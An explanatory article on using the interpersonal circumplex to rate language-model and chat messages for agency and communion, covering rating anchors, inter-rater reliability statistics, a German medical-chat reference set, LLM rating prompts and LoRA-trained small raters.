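# Rating language-model messages on agency and communion with the interpersonal circumplex

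## The interpersonal circumplex and what it can say about a language model

The interpersonal circumplex is a circular map of the ways people act towards one another. Its vertical axis, agency, runs from submissive at the bottom to dominant at the top. Its horizontal axis, communion, runs from cold or hostile on the left to warm on the right. Psychologists drew the map in the 1950s to describe patients, and have since used it to study families, work teams and everyday writing. A few researchers now apply it to large language models by scoring each message on both axes. In the most direct attempt, *Dynamic Personality Adaptation in Large Language Models via State Machines*, Pielage, Hätscher and colleagues (2026) at the University of Münster scored German chat messages and used the scores to adjust the manner of a simulated patient for medical training.

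Suppose a user asks what to do about a landlord who has kept the deposit on a flat. Here are four invented replies, one for each quarter of the circle.

| Quadrant | Angles | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-dominant | 0–90° | "You have a good case, so let's get that money back. Send a written demand today with a 14-day deadline, and show me the draft first." |
| Cold-dominant | 90–180° | "Send a written demand with a 14-day deadline. You should have photographed the flat when you left." |
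| Cold-submissive | 180–270° | "Hard to say. The rules vary. You would have to ask someone else." |
| Warm-submissive | 270–360° | "I'm so sorry, how stressful! A letter might help, but you know your landlord best, and I'm happy to go with whatever you prefer." |

The two dominant replies give the same advice and differ only in manner. Both take charge by issuing instructions and setting a deadline, while the submissive replies leave the decision to the user. On the other axis, the warm replies side with the user, and the cold ones are distant or critical.

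Clinical definitions of the axes can also include motives. *Interpersonal Problems and the Alternative Model of Personality Disorders* (Schiemainski, Kunz and colleagues, 2025) ties agency to a person's sense of autonomy and communion to the desire for intimacy and solidarity. *Distant and Distressed* (Peters, de Jong and aan het Rot, 2026), which sorts 1,800 people into the same four quadrants, defines the axes in more behavioural terms. Agency runs from passivity to dominance or assertion, and communion runs from distance to friendliness. Of the two, only the behavioural definition carries over to text, because a reader cannot see motives in a chat message.

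### Angle and distance

Most questionnaires divide the circle further, into eight octants of 45 degrees, counted anticlockwise from the warm pole. The names below are the psychologist Jerry Wiggins's, as given in *A Brief Assessment of the Interpersonal Circumplex* (Markey and Markey, 2009). The adjectives come from *Seamless Interaction* (2025), which describes a large dataset of recorded two-person conversations.

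| Code | Name | Centre | Example adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM | Warm-Agreeable | 0° | sympathetic, cooperative |
| NO | Gregarious-Extraverted | 45° | outgoing, friendly |
| PA | Assured-Dominant | 90° | confident, determined |
| BC | Arrogant-Calculating | 135° | arrogant, aggressive |
| DE | Cold-Hearted | 180° | insensitive, impolite |
| FG | Aloof-Introverted | 225° | distant, inhibited |
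| HI | Unassured-Submissive | 270° | timid, lazy |
| JK | Unassuming-Ingenuous | 315° | modest, accommodating |

Labels such as "arrogant-calculating" describe people, and some of them are harsh. The message "Restart the server, then read the log" leans cold-dominant, but it isn't arrogant or calculating. Labels that only give the direction, such as "cold-dominant", suit a message better.

The angle of a position on the circumplex gives the kind of behaviour, and its distance from the centre gives the behaviour's strength. *Expressing social attitudes in virtual agents for social training games* (2014) used this scheme for virtual characters, placing each attitude along a line from the centre at a distance set by its intensity.

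One of Pielage and colleagues' prompts sets a dominance scale from 0 (very submissive) to 10 (very dominant). A message might score 8 for agency on this scale and 9 for communion on a matching one. Subtracting the midpoint of 5 from each score gives an agency *a* of 3 and a communion *c* of 4. The message's distance from the center is √(*a*² + *c*²) = 5. Its angle has a tangent of *a*/*c*, and the signs of *a* and *c* determine the quadrant. Here the angle is about 37 degrees, which is in the NO octant (22.5 to 67.5 degrees).

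A message with 6 on both scales has coordinates of 1 and 1 and an angle of 45 degrees, so it also belongs to NO. But if a rater had scored its agency one point lower, it would sit at 0 degrees, in LM. The stronger message stays in its octant when either score moves by a point. The angle therefore means very little near the centre. Clinical researchers have a rule for a related problem. When Schiemainski and colleagues place a questionnaire scale on the circle, they interpret its angle only if its amplitude, the counterpart of distance, meets a threshold of .15. Anyone who sorts messages into octants needs a similar rule.

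Scoring each axis separately from 0 to 10 also creates a small geometric problem, because the possible scores fill a square rather than a circle. A message with the maximum score on both axes lies 7.1 units from the centre, while a purely dominant message can reach only 5. Raw distance therefore overstates how extreme messages near the diagonals are. Pielage and colleagues treat the axes as independent, with five levels on each, so their system in effect uses a grid of 25 cells.

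### From Leary's circle to agency and communion

Timothy Leary set out the circle, which some sources still call Leary's Rose, in *Interpersonal Diagnosis of Personality* (1957). Its original axes were power and love. Leary had studied records of adults talking and picked out small, recurring, automatic ways of reacting to another person that did not depend on the topic. His method is convenient for rating messages because the units he identified were already observable behaviour.

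Wiggins turned the circle into a measuring instrument. Yik (2010), in *Affect and interpersonal behaviors*, traces the work to a 1979 model and to adjective scales drawn from a large existing pool of trait words. The published version has 64 adjectives, some so rare ("ironhearted", "boastless") that researchers often hand out a glossary. Markey and Markey therefore wrote a replacement with 32 short phrases, such as "Love large parties".

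Their study also tested whether behaviour forms a circle, in which neighbouring octants correlate positively, octants at right angles do not correlate, and opposite octants correlate negatively. In a sample of about 250 adults, scores on the assured-dominant scale correlated .42 with the gregarious scale next to it, .01 with the warm scale at a right angle and −.64 with the submissive scale opposite. The circular model implies 288 predictions about which correlations should be larger than which others, and 287 of them held.

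That is strong support, but it comes from people describing themselves, so it does not show that ratings of chatbot text also form a circle. A study that collects only two scores per message cannot test this, because it has no octant scales to correlate, so it has to take the circular structure from research on people.

The axes take their current names from David Bakan's 1966 book *The Duality of Human Existence*, which used "agency" and "communion" for two broad sides of human life, pursuing one's own goals and belonging with others. Psychologists later applied these terms to the circumplex. Older terms are still used, so a paper on "dominance" or "control" is usually about the vertical axis, and a paper on "love", "warmth" or "affiliation" is usually about the horizontal one.

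### Complementarity

Interpersonal theory also predicts how the other person will respond. Each behaviour invites a response with a similar amount of communion and the opposite amount of agency (Kaurin, Pilkonis and Wright, 2022, *Attachment Manifestations in Daily Interpersonal Interactions*). Warmth invites warmth, coldness invites coldness, and dominance and submission invite each other. On the circumplex, the predicted response is the behaviour's reflection across the horizontal axis, so behaviour at 45 degrees (warm-dominant) invites behaviour at 315 degrees (warm-submissive), and behaviour at 135 degrees invites behaviour at 225. Meeting warmth with less warmth, or dominance with dominance, is anti-complementary, and the theory predicts that the participants will find such an exchange unpleasant.

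Complementarity describes how people are expected to respond to each other, so the reply it predicts is not always a good one for a chatbot to give. A user who opens with "Sorry, this is probably a stupid question" is being warm and submissive, and the complementary reply kindly takes charge, which most people would want. A user who writes "Wrong. Do it again" is being cold and dominant, and the complementary reply is sullen compliance, which few people would want from an assistant. Pielage and colleagues list persistent friendliness, whatever the user does, among the fixed defaults that limit current models. This friendliness is a defect in a patient simulator, since real patients react to rudeness, but it may well be the right design for a help desk.

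Complementarity is also less consistent in practice than in theory, and harder to observe. In *Variance Decomposition of the Continuous Assessment of Interpersonal Dynamics (CAID) system*, observers rated conversations between parents and teenagers moment by moment. Differences between families accounted for 30.2% of the variation in average complementarity on warmth, but only 9.9% on dominance. About half the variation on dominance involved the rater. Some raters saw more complementarity overall, and some saw it in particular pairs where others did not. Any claim that a user and a chatbot fell into complementary roles on the agency axis therefore needs ratings from more than one rater.

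Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, treat it as an open question whether people respond to a machine's dominance as they would to a person's. They propose negotiation experiments that would pair agents at every combination of warmth and dominance, to find out where contrasting styles do better and where matching styles do.

### The Big Five and competence

Two of the Big Five personality traits, extraversion and agreeableness, overlap heavily with the circumplex. Markey and Markey located extraversion at 43 degrees and agreeableness at 317, with strengths of .74 and .65 on a measure that works like a correlation. The other three traits, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness, averaged .17. Extraversion and agreeableness lie in roughly the same plane as the circumplex, but their axes are rotated relative to it. Sources differ on the angle. Markey and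 Markey cite 45 to 60 degrees, while *PsychAdapter*, a method for generating text that reflects chosen traits, uses a formula with 22.5.

Agreeableness, at 317 degrees, mixes warmth with yielding, so a chatbot that backed down more often could score higher on agreeableness without becoming warmer. Separate scores for agency and communion would show which of the two had changed. Extraversion and agreeableness fit the circle more neatly when each is divided in two. *Unifying the aspects of the big five, the interpersonal circumplex* (2013) split extraversion into assertiveness and enthusiasm, and agreeableness into compassion and politeness, and found in three samples that the four aspects lined up with octants.

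The other related framework, warmth and competence, is easier to confuse with the circumplex. Research on stereotypes commonly uses it to sort impressions of people, and some authors treat competence as another word for agency. *The Limits of the Primacy of Morality Hypothesis* groups competence, agency and ability into one "vertical" dimension. Abele, Hauke and colleagues (2016), in *Facets of the Fundamental Content Dimensions*, separate them. Using data from 1,808 people in Europe, Asia, Australia and the United States, they divided agency in the broad sense into assertiveness (ambition, confidence) and competence (ability, intelligence). Assertiveness was linked to valuing power and status in all five countries compared, but the link for competence fell below the study's threshold in four of them.

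The vertical axis of the circumplex, agency, covers assertiveness but not competence. The distinction matters more for chatbots than for most people, because a model can easily be both very competent and very deferential. A reply that diagnoses a software fault correctly and then adds "but you know your system far better than I do" is high in competence and low in agency. A reply that orders the user to reinstall everything for no good reason is the reverse. A rater who scores a reply as more dominant because it is correct is measuring competence instead of agency.

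Abele and colleagues also split communion into warmth and morality, which covers fairness and honesty. The horizontal axis corresponds only to warmth, so a friendly message that contains a lie still counts as warm.

### Three things called a model's personality

People who write about the personality of a language model may have any of three things in mind.

They may mean a language model's answers to a questionnaire. A researcher asks the model how much it agrees with statements about itself and adds up the replies, as with a human volunteer.

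People who call a language model dominant or warm may mean the manner that observers see in its text. Readers judge that manner from what the model wrote to a user, not from its descriptions of itself.

Or they may mean a persona that someone told the model to adopt. Vaccaro and Curhan would assign an agent a target such as 50 out of 100 for both warmth and dominance. They warn that such numbers are not calibrated, so a step from 60 to 70 in warmth may change behaviour by a different amount than a step from 70 to 80.

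A model's self-description, its assigned persona and the text it writes can differ. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) found an average correlation of only .09 between models' self-descriptions and human ratings of their text, though *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) shows that the link varies with the task. An assigned persona is an instruction, and raters need to check the text to see whether the model followed it.

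Circumplex ratings of a chatbot's messages measure how the messages come across to the people who rate them. Rating a reply as "warm" doesn't imply that the model has feelings, or motives of the sort that agency and communion name in people. Human writing has been rated in a similar way. *Women are Warmer but No Less Assertive than Men*, a study of language on Facebook, rated the topics people wrote about for affiliation and assertiveness, which are the same two axes under other names. Such ratings don't depend on what the writer feels. Readers can largely agree that a form letter from a bank is cold, even though no one at the bank felt anything while the computer printed it. Vaccaro and Curhan put a similar caution first among the limits of their method, noting that visible warmth or dominance in an agent need not reflect the stable dispositions that lie behind it in a human negotiator.

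### One message, one moment

A trait describes how someone differs from other people on average and across most situations, as *Using Interpersonal Dimensions of Personality and Personality Pathology* puts it in a study of ruptures between therapists and patients. A message is a single act, so it can be dominant even when its author is a gentle person, as in "Stop. Don't touch that wire."

*Seamless Interaction* uses the term "interpersonal stance" for the way a person approaches a given interaction, with the intentions, emotions and expectations of that occasion. Pielage and colleagues speak of "momentary" personality. Both terms imply that a score applies only to the message, in its place in the conversation.

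Researchers need repeated ratings of the same person to infer traits from behaviour in particular moments. Kaurin and colleagues asked 263 students to rate their own behaviour and their partner's after each conversation of at least five minutes, for a week. The 3,971 reports let them separate differences between students from changes within the same student from one conversation to the next, which would have been impossible with a single report per student.

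A chatbot raises a similar difficulty. Its reply depends on what the user wrote and on any hidden instructions from the company that deployed it, and the same model can answer the same request differently on a second try. Contreras therefore collected five answers from each model to each of 20 prompts before comparing models. One warm reply to the tenant with the missing deposit could come from a model that is warm to everyone, one that is warm to people in trouble, or one that happened to be warm that time.

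Pielage and colleagues point out that real conversations contain many utterances, such as "Okay" and "No", that have no clear position on one axis or the other. A rater who must give a number will most likely choose one near the middle. A midpoint score can therefore mean either that a message balanced leading and yielding or that it was too short to judge.

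## Writing the rating instructions and collecting human ratings

People have to score the messages before anyone can check how well a model scores them. Their combined score is the reference rating, which depends on how the instructions define each axis, how much of the conversation the raters see, and what they can do when a message gives no evidence for a rating.

### Anchors

An anchor is the description of a point on a scale, usually one of its ends. Anchors for agency vary little. Pielage and colleagues use "very submissive" and "very dominant" in their prompts. *Using Interpersonal Dimensions of Personality and Personality Pathology* describes the Continuous Assessment of Interpersonal Dynamics (CAID), in which psychologists rate video with a joystick and also look for people "taking control" or "giving control". The CAID wording suits text better, because a reader can point to the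 sentence where the writer gives an instruction or hands over a decision. "Dominant" on its own also suggests a loud voice or an overbearing person.

The wording for the cold end of the communion axis varies more. In CAID it covers people who are cold, unfriendly or distant. *Physiological responses to affiliation during conversation*, a joystick study of men with and without Asperger syndrome, labelled it "maximally hostile", and the Münster prompts also end in hostility. The message "Form attached." is distant, but few people would call it hostile. On a scale from 0 to 10, a rater might give it a 2 if the bottom means "distant" and a 4 if the bottom means "hostile". Scores from the two scales would therefore differ systematically even when the rater's impression of the message was the same. Chatbots rarely insult anyone, so a hostile end also leaves much of the scale unused.

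For their work on communication-training software, Vaassen and Daelemans (2011), in *Automatic Emotion Classification for Interpersonal Communication*, asked annotators whether each sentence was "task-oriented (opposed)" or "relationship-oriented (together)". They define the horizontal axis by a speaker's willingness to cooperate, but a sentence about a task, such as "Let's sort out the second paragraph first", can be very cooperative. Raters who took the question literally would put most of a coding assistant's output on the cold side.

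Anchors for chatbot messages could look like this:

| Score | Agency | Communion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Leaves every decision to the user, or asks to be led | Curt, dismissive or critical of the user |
| 5 | Gives information without leading or yielding | Civil and matter-of-fact |
| 10 | Gives orders and leaves no room for choice | Openly caring or affectionate |
| No score | The text gives no clue about who leads | The text gives no clue about friendliness |

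Example messages also help if each is extreme on only one axis. "Shut up and do as I say" is a bad example of high agency because raters may learn that dominance is rude.

### Numbers or octants

Vaassen and Daelemans had their annotators choose an octant for each sentence. Annotators first chose between together (warm) and opposed, and between above (dominant) and below (submissive), then decided which of the two dimensions was more strongly present. A warm-dominant sentence was labeled "leading" if dominance was stronger and "helping" if warmth was stronger.

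This procedure's octants are offset by 22.5 degrees from Wiggins's. A purely dominant message falls in the middle of Wiggins's assured-dominant octant, but on Leary's Rose, as Vaassen and Daelemans use it, the axes are boundaries, so the same message falls on the line between "leading" and "competitive". Pooling labels from both schemes will create disagreements that the raters did not cause.

Numerical scores avoid the problem, since a researcher can convert them to either set of octants later. They also show how close two raters are, for example when one scores a message's agency at 7 and the other at 8. An ordinary count of matching labels loses this information. If one rater chooses "leading" and another "helping", they are counted as disagreeing just as much as if the second had chosen "withdrawn", which is on the far side of the circle.

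A finer scale doesn't make raters more precise. The joystick in *Physiological responses to affiliation during conversation* could register 65,536 positions on each axis, far more than any observer could tell apart. An 11-point scale is probably enough for rating text.

### How much the rater reads

A rater can score a sentence, a message or a whole conversation. In preliminary comparisons, Pielage and colleagues found that scoring whole messages worked better than scoring sentences, because the revealing words are often concentrated in one part of a message. For example, "I'm so sorry to hear that. Send the letter today" contains a warm sentence and a commanding one, and scoring them separately misses that the message as a whole is warm-dominant. However, when whole messages are scored, a long reply that starts affectionately and ends curtly may get the same middling score as one that is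 matter-of-fact throughout. A single score for a conversation measures whether the assistant was friendly overall, but can't show when its manner changed.

The rater may also need to see the previous turn. "Okay" is submissive after "Do it my way", but it accepts control after "Shall I leave the decision to you?" Vaassen and Daelemans gave their annotators isolated sentences and concluded that classification would be too difficult without some context. Their project then moved on to full conversations. *deLearyous*, by Vaassen, Wauters and colleagues, describes a training game in which the player is a manager dealing with an employee's reaction to the end of free company parking. A professional communication coach played the employee in 11 conversations, speaking on camera while the player typed. Annotators then placed every sentence on the circumplex using the audio, video and text.

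For their test of agreement, however, they had the annotators place 50 sentences from the transcript alone. They argued that the finished game would have to work from text, with little awareness of context. Giving human raters the same information as the automatic rater is a good principle for any reference set, but it meant that they never measured how much agreement improves when people can read the previous turn. A study of chatbot messages could easily measure this by giving half the raters only the message and the other half the previous turn as well.

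### "Okay", and other messages with nothing to score

A midpoint score suits a neutral message such as "The office opens at nine and closes at five", but not "Okay" on its own, which may be meek, impatient or friendly. Both Antwerp studies offered annotators a neutral option, which Vaassen and Daelemans reserved for sentences with no emotional charge. Neither study describes a separate option for sentences that annotators couldn't place, so annotators probably marked those as neutral too.

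Joysticks have a similar defect. In *Physiological responses to affiliation during conversation*, the stick rested at the midpoint of both axes, so an observer who was unsure or had stopped paying attention would have recorded a neutral rating.

Each axis needs its own "cannot judge" button, because a message may be clear on one axis and impossible to judge on the other. For example, "No" in reply to an order is plainly a refusal to be led, but it could be said kindly or coldly. The researcher also needs a rule for combining the answers. With three raters, a message could keep its agency score if at least two of them gave a number, and otherwise drop out of the agency results. The number of dropped messages is worth publishing, because leaving them out makes the test easier than real conversation. Vaassen and Daelemans removed 31 purely neutral sentences from their 740 before training any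 classifier. The share of such messages could be much larger in a chat log, where people often write "Okay" and "Thanks".

### Four annotators and 740 Dutch sentences

Most of the 740 sentences came from books that teach Leary's Rose. An e-learning company and colleagues of Vaassen and Daelemans wrote the rest. One example is "So what do you think I should do now?", labeled "dependent" in the dataset, an octant on the warm-submissive side. People disagreed about how to place the sentences, even though textbook sentences ought to be easier to place than ordinary talk because they were written to illustrate a position.

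Four annotators received a short introduction to the Rose and labelled the same random 50 sentences. Six months after the first round, the original annotator labelled the whole dataset again. Vaassen and Daelemans measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the four quadrants are equally common, two annotators who guess will agree on 25% of sentences. Agreement on 51.3% of sentences is therefore (0.513 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 35%, of the way from guessing to perfect agreement. Vaassen and Daelemans report a similar kappa for quadrants, using a version of the formula for more than two annotators.

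| Measure | Quadrants | Octants |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa, four annotators, 50 sentences | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Kappa, first annotator against the same person six months later | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Average overlap between the main annotator and the others | 51.3% | 36.0% |
| Accuracy of the best classifier | 52.1% | 34.8% |
| Accuracy of random guessing | 25.4% | 13.1% |

The second row is the most informative because it compares one person's labels with their own earlier ones. Some disagreement between people comes from different ideas of what counts as dominant or warm, and better instructions might reduce it. Inconsistency within one person's labels must have another cause. Many sentences may lie close to a boundary, or they may support two readings, with the annotator noticing a different one each time.

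The classifiers were support vector machines, a standard method of learning to sort examples into categories. Their features were counts of words, word stems and short strings of letters. The ten most useful features included question marks, exclamation marks and the Dutch pronouns for "we", the polite "you" and the familiar "you". The best classifier that used only single words put 48.1% of sentences in the right quadrant. Vaassen and Daelemans then tried every combination of up to three types of feature, and the best reached 52.1%.

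That is slightly above the 51.3% they had set as the upper limit, but it doesn't show that the classifier was as good as a person. The human figure is based on only 50 sentences, so for any one pair of annotators it could easily be ten percentage points too high or too low. The classifier's figure is the best of many attempts on the same data, so it overstates the classifier's performance. The comparison also favored the classifier because it had learned from the dataset's labels, including any habits of the person who assigned them, while the other annotators had only the short introduction. A fairer target is the original annotator's consistency over six months. A kappa of 0.50 on four equally common quadrants corresponds to about 62% overlap, and the classifier was well short of that.

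In the follow-up, Vaassen and colleagues enlarged the dataset to 2,091 sentences, including 1,143 from the car-park conversations, and gave the classifier both speakers' previous positions. It reached 55.0% on the four quadrants plus neutral and 42.6% on the octants plus neutral. Because the sentences and categories also changed, it is unclear how much of the gain came from context. The average F-score, which weights rare and common categories equally, was only 38.0% for quadrants, compared with about 51% in the earlier study. The classifier probably did well on common labels and badly on rare ones.

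The follow-up also repeats the figures of 51.3% and 36.0%, but describes them as averages over all six pairs of the four annotators. The first paper had compared the main annotator with each of the other three, which gives three pairs. The difference is small, but it shows that the definition of a human benchmark can easily change between papers.

### Why disagreement limits the test

Suppose a hundred readers would give a message an average agency rating of 6. Three of them are the raters, and they give it 4, 7 and 7, so the reference rating is the median, 7. A model that answers 6 has matched the average of the hundred readers, but the test counts its answer as wrong.

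Across a set of messages, such errors limit how closely an automatic rater can be expected to correlate with the reference ratings. If the reliability of those ratings is *R*, meaning that a share *R* of their variation reflects real differences between messages, even a perfect automatic rater has an expected correlation of only √*R* with them. This limit is about 0.89 for a reliability of 0.80 and about 0.71 for a reliability of 0.50. Near the limit, the test can't distinguish a good automatic rater from a better one. An automatic rater that exceeds it has most likely learned the quirks of the particular people who gave the reference ratings.

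Vaassen and colleagues also concluded that an objectively correct label probably doesn't exist. Their classifier passed on a list of possible positions with a probability for each, instead of a single answer. Reference ratings could also keep more than one answer. If one rater finds "As I said, the deadline is Friday" helpful and two find it irritated, their disagreement is information about the message that a single combined score hides. Keeping every rater's score preserves this information and takes no extra work.

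The annotators in Antwerp may have disagreed because a short introduction isn't enough training, so it may be too early to give up. Research with better-trained observers partly supports this explanation.

### Majority votes in police interviews

Dutch police trainers use Leary's circumplex to explain how suspects and interviewers respond to each other. Op den Akker, Bruijnes and colleagues wanted to build artificial suspects for a training game. In *Interpersonal stance in police interviews* (2013), they asked whether observers agree about the stances people take in an interview. Agreement was low for individual segments of speech. But when they gave each segment the label most observers had chosen, the resulting sequence showed the important changes in stance over the interview.

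Voting works because individual errors partly cancel out. If one observer misses a suspect's change from defiance to cooperation, the others may still catch it. But voting can't remove an error that most observers share. If Dutch observers generally hear a flat regional accent as cold, the majority vote will have the same bias.

In a later study, the same group measured accuracy separately from agreement (Bruijnes, op den Akker and colleagues, *The recognition of acted interpersonal stance in police interrogations*). Observers watched people acting as suspects, so the intended stance was known. They agreed more about some stances than others, and agreement did not always mean that they had recognised the stance the actor intended. This matters less for chatbots than for suspects, since circumplex ratings only record how a message comes across.

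### Rating with a joystick

CAID is the most thoroughly studied way of rating behaviour on the circumplex as it happens. A coder watches a video of two people and rates one of them at a time, using a joystick to move a dot around a square next to the video. The square's vertical axis is dominance and its horizontal axis is warmth. The computer records the dot's position every half second, from −1,000 to 1,000 on each axis.

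The coders in *Variance Decomposition of the Continuous Assessment of Interpersonal Dynamics (CAID) system* had more preparation than the Antwerp annotators. Ten students trained for eight hours and had to reach an agreement of at least .40 on practice videos. Five of them then rated each parent and teenager, and the researchers dropped whichever coder agreed least with the rest.

Researchers usually measure agreement on numerical scores with the intraclass correlation (ICC). In its simplest form it is

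ICC = variance between messages / (variance between messages + variance from raters' disagreement)

For CAID, moments or people take the place of messages. The ICC comes in several forms, which can give very different results for the same scores. The forms differ in whether they measure the reliability of a single rater or of the average of several raters. They also differ in whether a rater who always scores two points higher than everyone else counts as disagreeing.

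| Study | What the figure covers | Dominance | Warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Using Interpersonal Dimensions of Personality and Personality Pathology* | Combined ratings of six coders, three filmed therapy sessions | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Luo and Zhang, patients | Average ICC, 16 therapy sessions | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Luo and Zhang, therapists | Average ICC, 16 therapy sessions | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| *Variance Decomposition* | Each person's average in one conversation, four coders | 0.94 | 0.85 |

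The middle rows come from *A topological data analysis method for revealing dynamic changes in psychotherapy microprocesses* (Luo and Zhang, 2026), which also cites an earlier study with ICCs of 0.73 to 0.74 for dominance and 0.43 to 0.44 for warmth. The figures in the last row are higher partly because they concern a person's average over a whole conversation, which smooths out momentary differences between coders. When the same coders' ratings were used to measure how much a person varied within a conversation, reliability fell to 0.43 for warmth and 0.53 for dominance. For dominance, 41.3% of the differences in measured variability came from the coders, because some moved the joystick more than others.

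The formula for the last row also raises the reliabilities by counting a coder's particular reaction to a particular person, such as finding one teenager unusually cold, as part of the signal. If this reaction counted as error, the reliabilities would be about 0.84 for dominance and 0.75 for warmth.

In all four rows, agreement is higher for dominance than for warmth. Coders may find warmth harder to see, but the ICC also depends on how much the behaviour varies. In the family conversations, parents' dominance varied about twice as much from moment to moment as their warmth did, and the researchers suggest that this made changes in warmth harder to detect.

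The effect could be severe with chatbots. If raters' disagreement has a variance of 1 and the communion of the messages they score has a variance of 4, the ICC is 4/5, or 0.80. If the same raters score an assistant that is friendly nearly all the time, so that the variance between messages is only 1, the ICC drops to 0.50, even though the raters are just as careful. A low ICC for communion may therefore mean only that the messages were too similar. To test raters properly, a researcher needs messages from all around the circle, including cold ones that a commercial assistant rarely writes.

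### Material from all round the circle

*Seamless Interaction*, a dataset from Meta, is one possible source. It includes transcripts and more than 4,000 hours of recordings, covering about 65,000 short interactions. Roughly 3,460 of those hours are conversations that began with a prompt tied to one of eight stances, which correspond to Wiggins's octants. The researchers drew prompts evenly from all eight.

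Most of the participants are not actors. In their conversations, one speaker received a topic with a stance attached, and the other behaved naturally. One topic for the cold stance was a time someone had criticised the speaker unfairly. But a person can tell that story warmly, to a sympathetic listener, and the label would still be "cold". Professional actors got more detailed directions. In one scene, a modest citizen politely raises concerns about a zoning law with a council member, who answers with confidence and authority.

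In both cases the label records the prompt the speaker received, and no observer scored the result on the two axes. Some annotators described speakers' inner states in their own words, but only for about 5,100 selected moments. The researchers also estimate that the prompt doesn't properly match the recording in about 10% of interactions. The labels are therefore useful for choosing a varied sample, which people would then have to rate from scratch.

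Transcripts of speech are also an imperfect substitute for chat, because they lose the tone of voice that made a line friendly or sharp, and because people don't talk the way an assistant writes. But acted scenes would supply the cold and domineering lines missing from chatbot logs. It would be sensible to mix transcripts of these scenes with real chatbot messages and report rater agreement separately for each kind.

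### The Münster reference set

Pielage and colleagues built their reference set to match their system's intended use, German chat between patients and medical staff. It has 109 short and long messages from patients and doctors. The researchers checked the messages and edited some, but don't say whether any came from real consultations. Three people with a background in psychology rated each message on both axes, and the median of their scores became the reference rating.

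The ICC was 0.602 for agency and 0.581 for communion, which Pielage and colleagues call moderate to good for such a subjective task. They don't report the raters' instructions, the rating scale or whether the raters saw the preceding turn. They also don't say whether the ICC describes one rater or the average of three.

That last omission matters a great deal, and the Spearman-Brown formula shows how much. It predicts the reliability of an average of *k* raters from the reliability of one:

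*R*ₖ = *kR*₁ / (1 + (*k* − 1)*R*₁)

If 0.602 describes a single rater, the average of three has a reliability of (3 × 0.602) / (1 + 2 × 0.602) = 1.806 / 2.204, or about 0.82. If 0.602 already describes the average, the formula has to run backwards:

*R*₁ = *R*₃ / (3 − 2*R*₃) = 0.602 / 1.796 ≈ 0.34

| | Agency | Communion |
|---|---|---|
| Reported ICC | 0.602 | 0.581 |
| Average of three, if the ICC describes one rater | 0.82 | 0.81 |
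| One rater, if the ICC describes the average of three | 0.34 | 0.32 |

By the guidelines in *Variance Decomposition*, 0.82 is excellent and 0.34 is poor. To reach a reliability of 0.80 for agency, anyone repeating the exercise would need three raters under the first of these two readings and eight under the second.

Neither result applies exactly, because the formula is for averages and Pielage and colleagues used medians. They chose the median because an outlier affects it less. If the scores are 3, 4 and 9, for example, the median is 4 and the mean is 5.3. But if the raters' errors follow a normal distribution, the median of three ratings is only about as precise as the mean of 2.2. The reliability of the agency ratings would then be roughly 0.77 on the first reading and 0.53 on the second.

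By the square-root rule, a perfect automatic rater's scores should correlate with these medians at about 0.88 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. The three raters' individual scores would show which case is right.

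## Building an automatic rater

An automatic rater takes a message and returns a number for one axis, so each message needs two ratings, one for agency and one for communion. Pielage and colleagues built three kinds of rater. One is a large language model that follows written instructions. For the other two, they trained the small, 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, a language model from Alibaba, on example sentences.

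### Asking a model for a number

The short prompts ask for a single number from 0 to 10 and give only a label for each end of the scale, with no definitions. The scale runs from "very submissive" to "very dominant" for agency and from "very hostile" to "very friendly" for communion.

The long prompts describe the model as an assistant that analyses the dominance or friendliness of a sentence according to the circumplex. They repeat the scale and add one example each. The agency example is "Nein, Sie machen das so!" ("No, you do it like that!"), which should get a 10, and the communion example is "Ich hasse dich!" ("I hate you!"), which should get a 0. Both prompts refer to "a sentence", although the system scores whole messages. They don't specify how to score a message with several sentences, so a model might average them or use the most striking one.

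Pielage and colleagues wrote the instructions in English, although the messages were in German, because earlier research had found that models, which learn mostly from English text, follow English instructions better. Small models sometimes replied with text instead of a number, and giving them examples made this less common. For models that supported it, the researchers also wrote the start of the reply, so that the model only had to add the number.

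### One example at the end of the scale

"No, you do it like that!" is bossy, but people write far more domineering things. If it scores 10 on agency, "Be quiet and do as you're told" can't score any higher, and an ordinary instruction such as "Please bring your insurance card" might rise to 7. "I hate you!", by contrast, is about as hostile as a chat message gets. A curt "Form attached." looks almost friendly next to it and might also get a higher communion score as a result.

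The effect could also go the other way, with the model giving extreme scores only to messages that resemble the example and scoring everything else near the middle. The agency example is a blunt contradiction with an exclamation mark, so it is cold as well as dominant. "Leave it to me, I'll get you an appointment today" takes charge just as firmly but looks nothing like the example, so the model might score its agency near the middle.

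Research on other rating tasks shows that examples can shift scores, but not which way they would shift ratings of agency and communion. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) altered the prompts of models that grade answers. Reordering the scoring criteria or relabeling the scores had little effect on the overall distribution of grades for most models, but attaching a score to a reference answer had a large effect.

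Ayesh, Mohammad and Ousidhoum (2026), in *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text*, tested models on social media posts that people had rated for how trustworthy, sociable and competent they made someone look. Some prompts had no examples, and others had eight or nine that covered the whole seven-point scale. For sociability on that scale, three of the six models did worse with examples and three did better, although the paper says that examples consistently made results worse. The researchers also examined 39 answers that GPT-4o gave with examples and that were far from both the human rating and its answer without examples. Of these, 32 were "neutral", so even a balanced set of examples can apparently push scores towards the middle.

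The Münster comparison can't isolate the effect of the example, because the long prompt also adds a role and the name of the circumplex. A cleaner test would change only the example, using one that scores 0, 5 or 10, or none at all. If the average score of ordinary messages changed, the example would be the cause.

### Two ways to train a small model

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheap way to fine-tune a language model. Most of a model's parameters sit in large tables of numbers called weight matrices. LoRA leaves each chosen matrix *W* as it is and learns a correction to add to it:

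*W*′ = *W* + (α/*r*)*BA*

*B* is a tall, narrow matrix with *r* columns, and *A* is a short, wide one with *r* rows. The number *r* is the rank. If *W* has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, a correction of rank 16 has 32,000 numbers to learn instead of a million. Pielage and colleagues used a rank of 16 and an α of 32, which doubles the weight of the correction. They trained one correction for each axis, going through the data five times. The trained model still receives a short prompt and writes its score as text.

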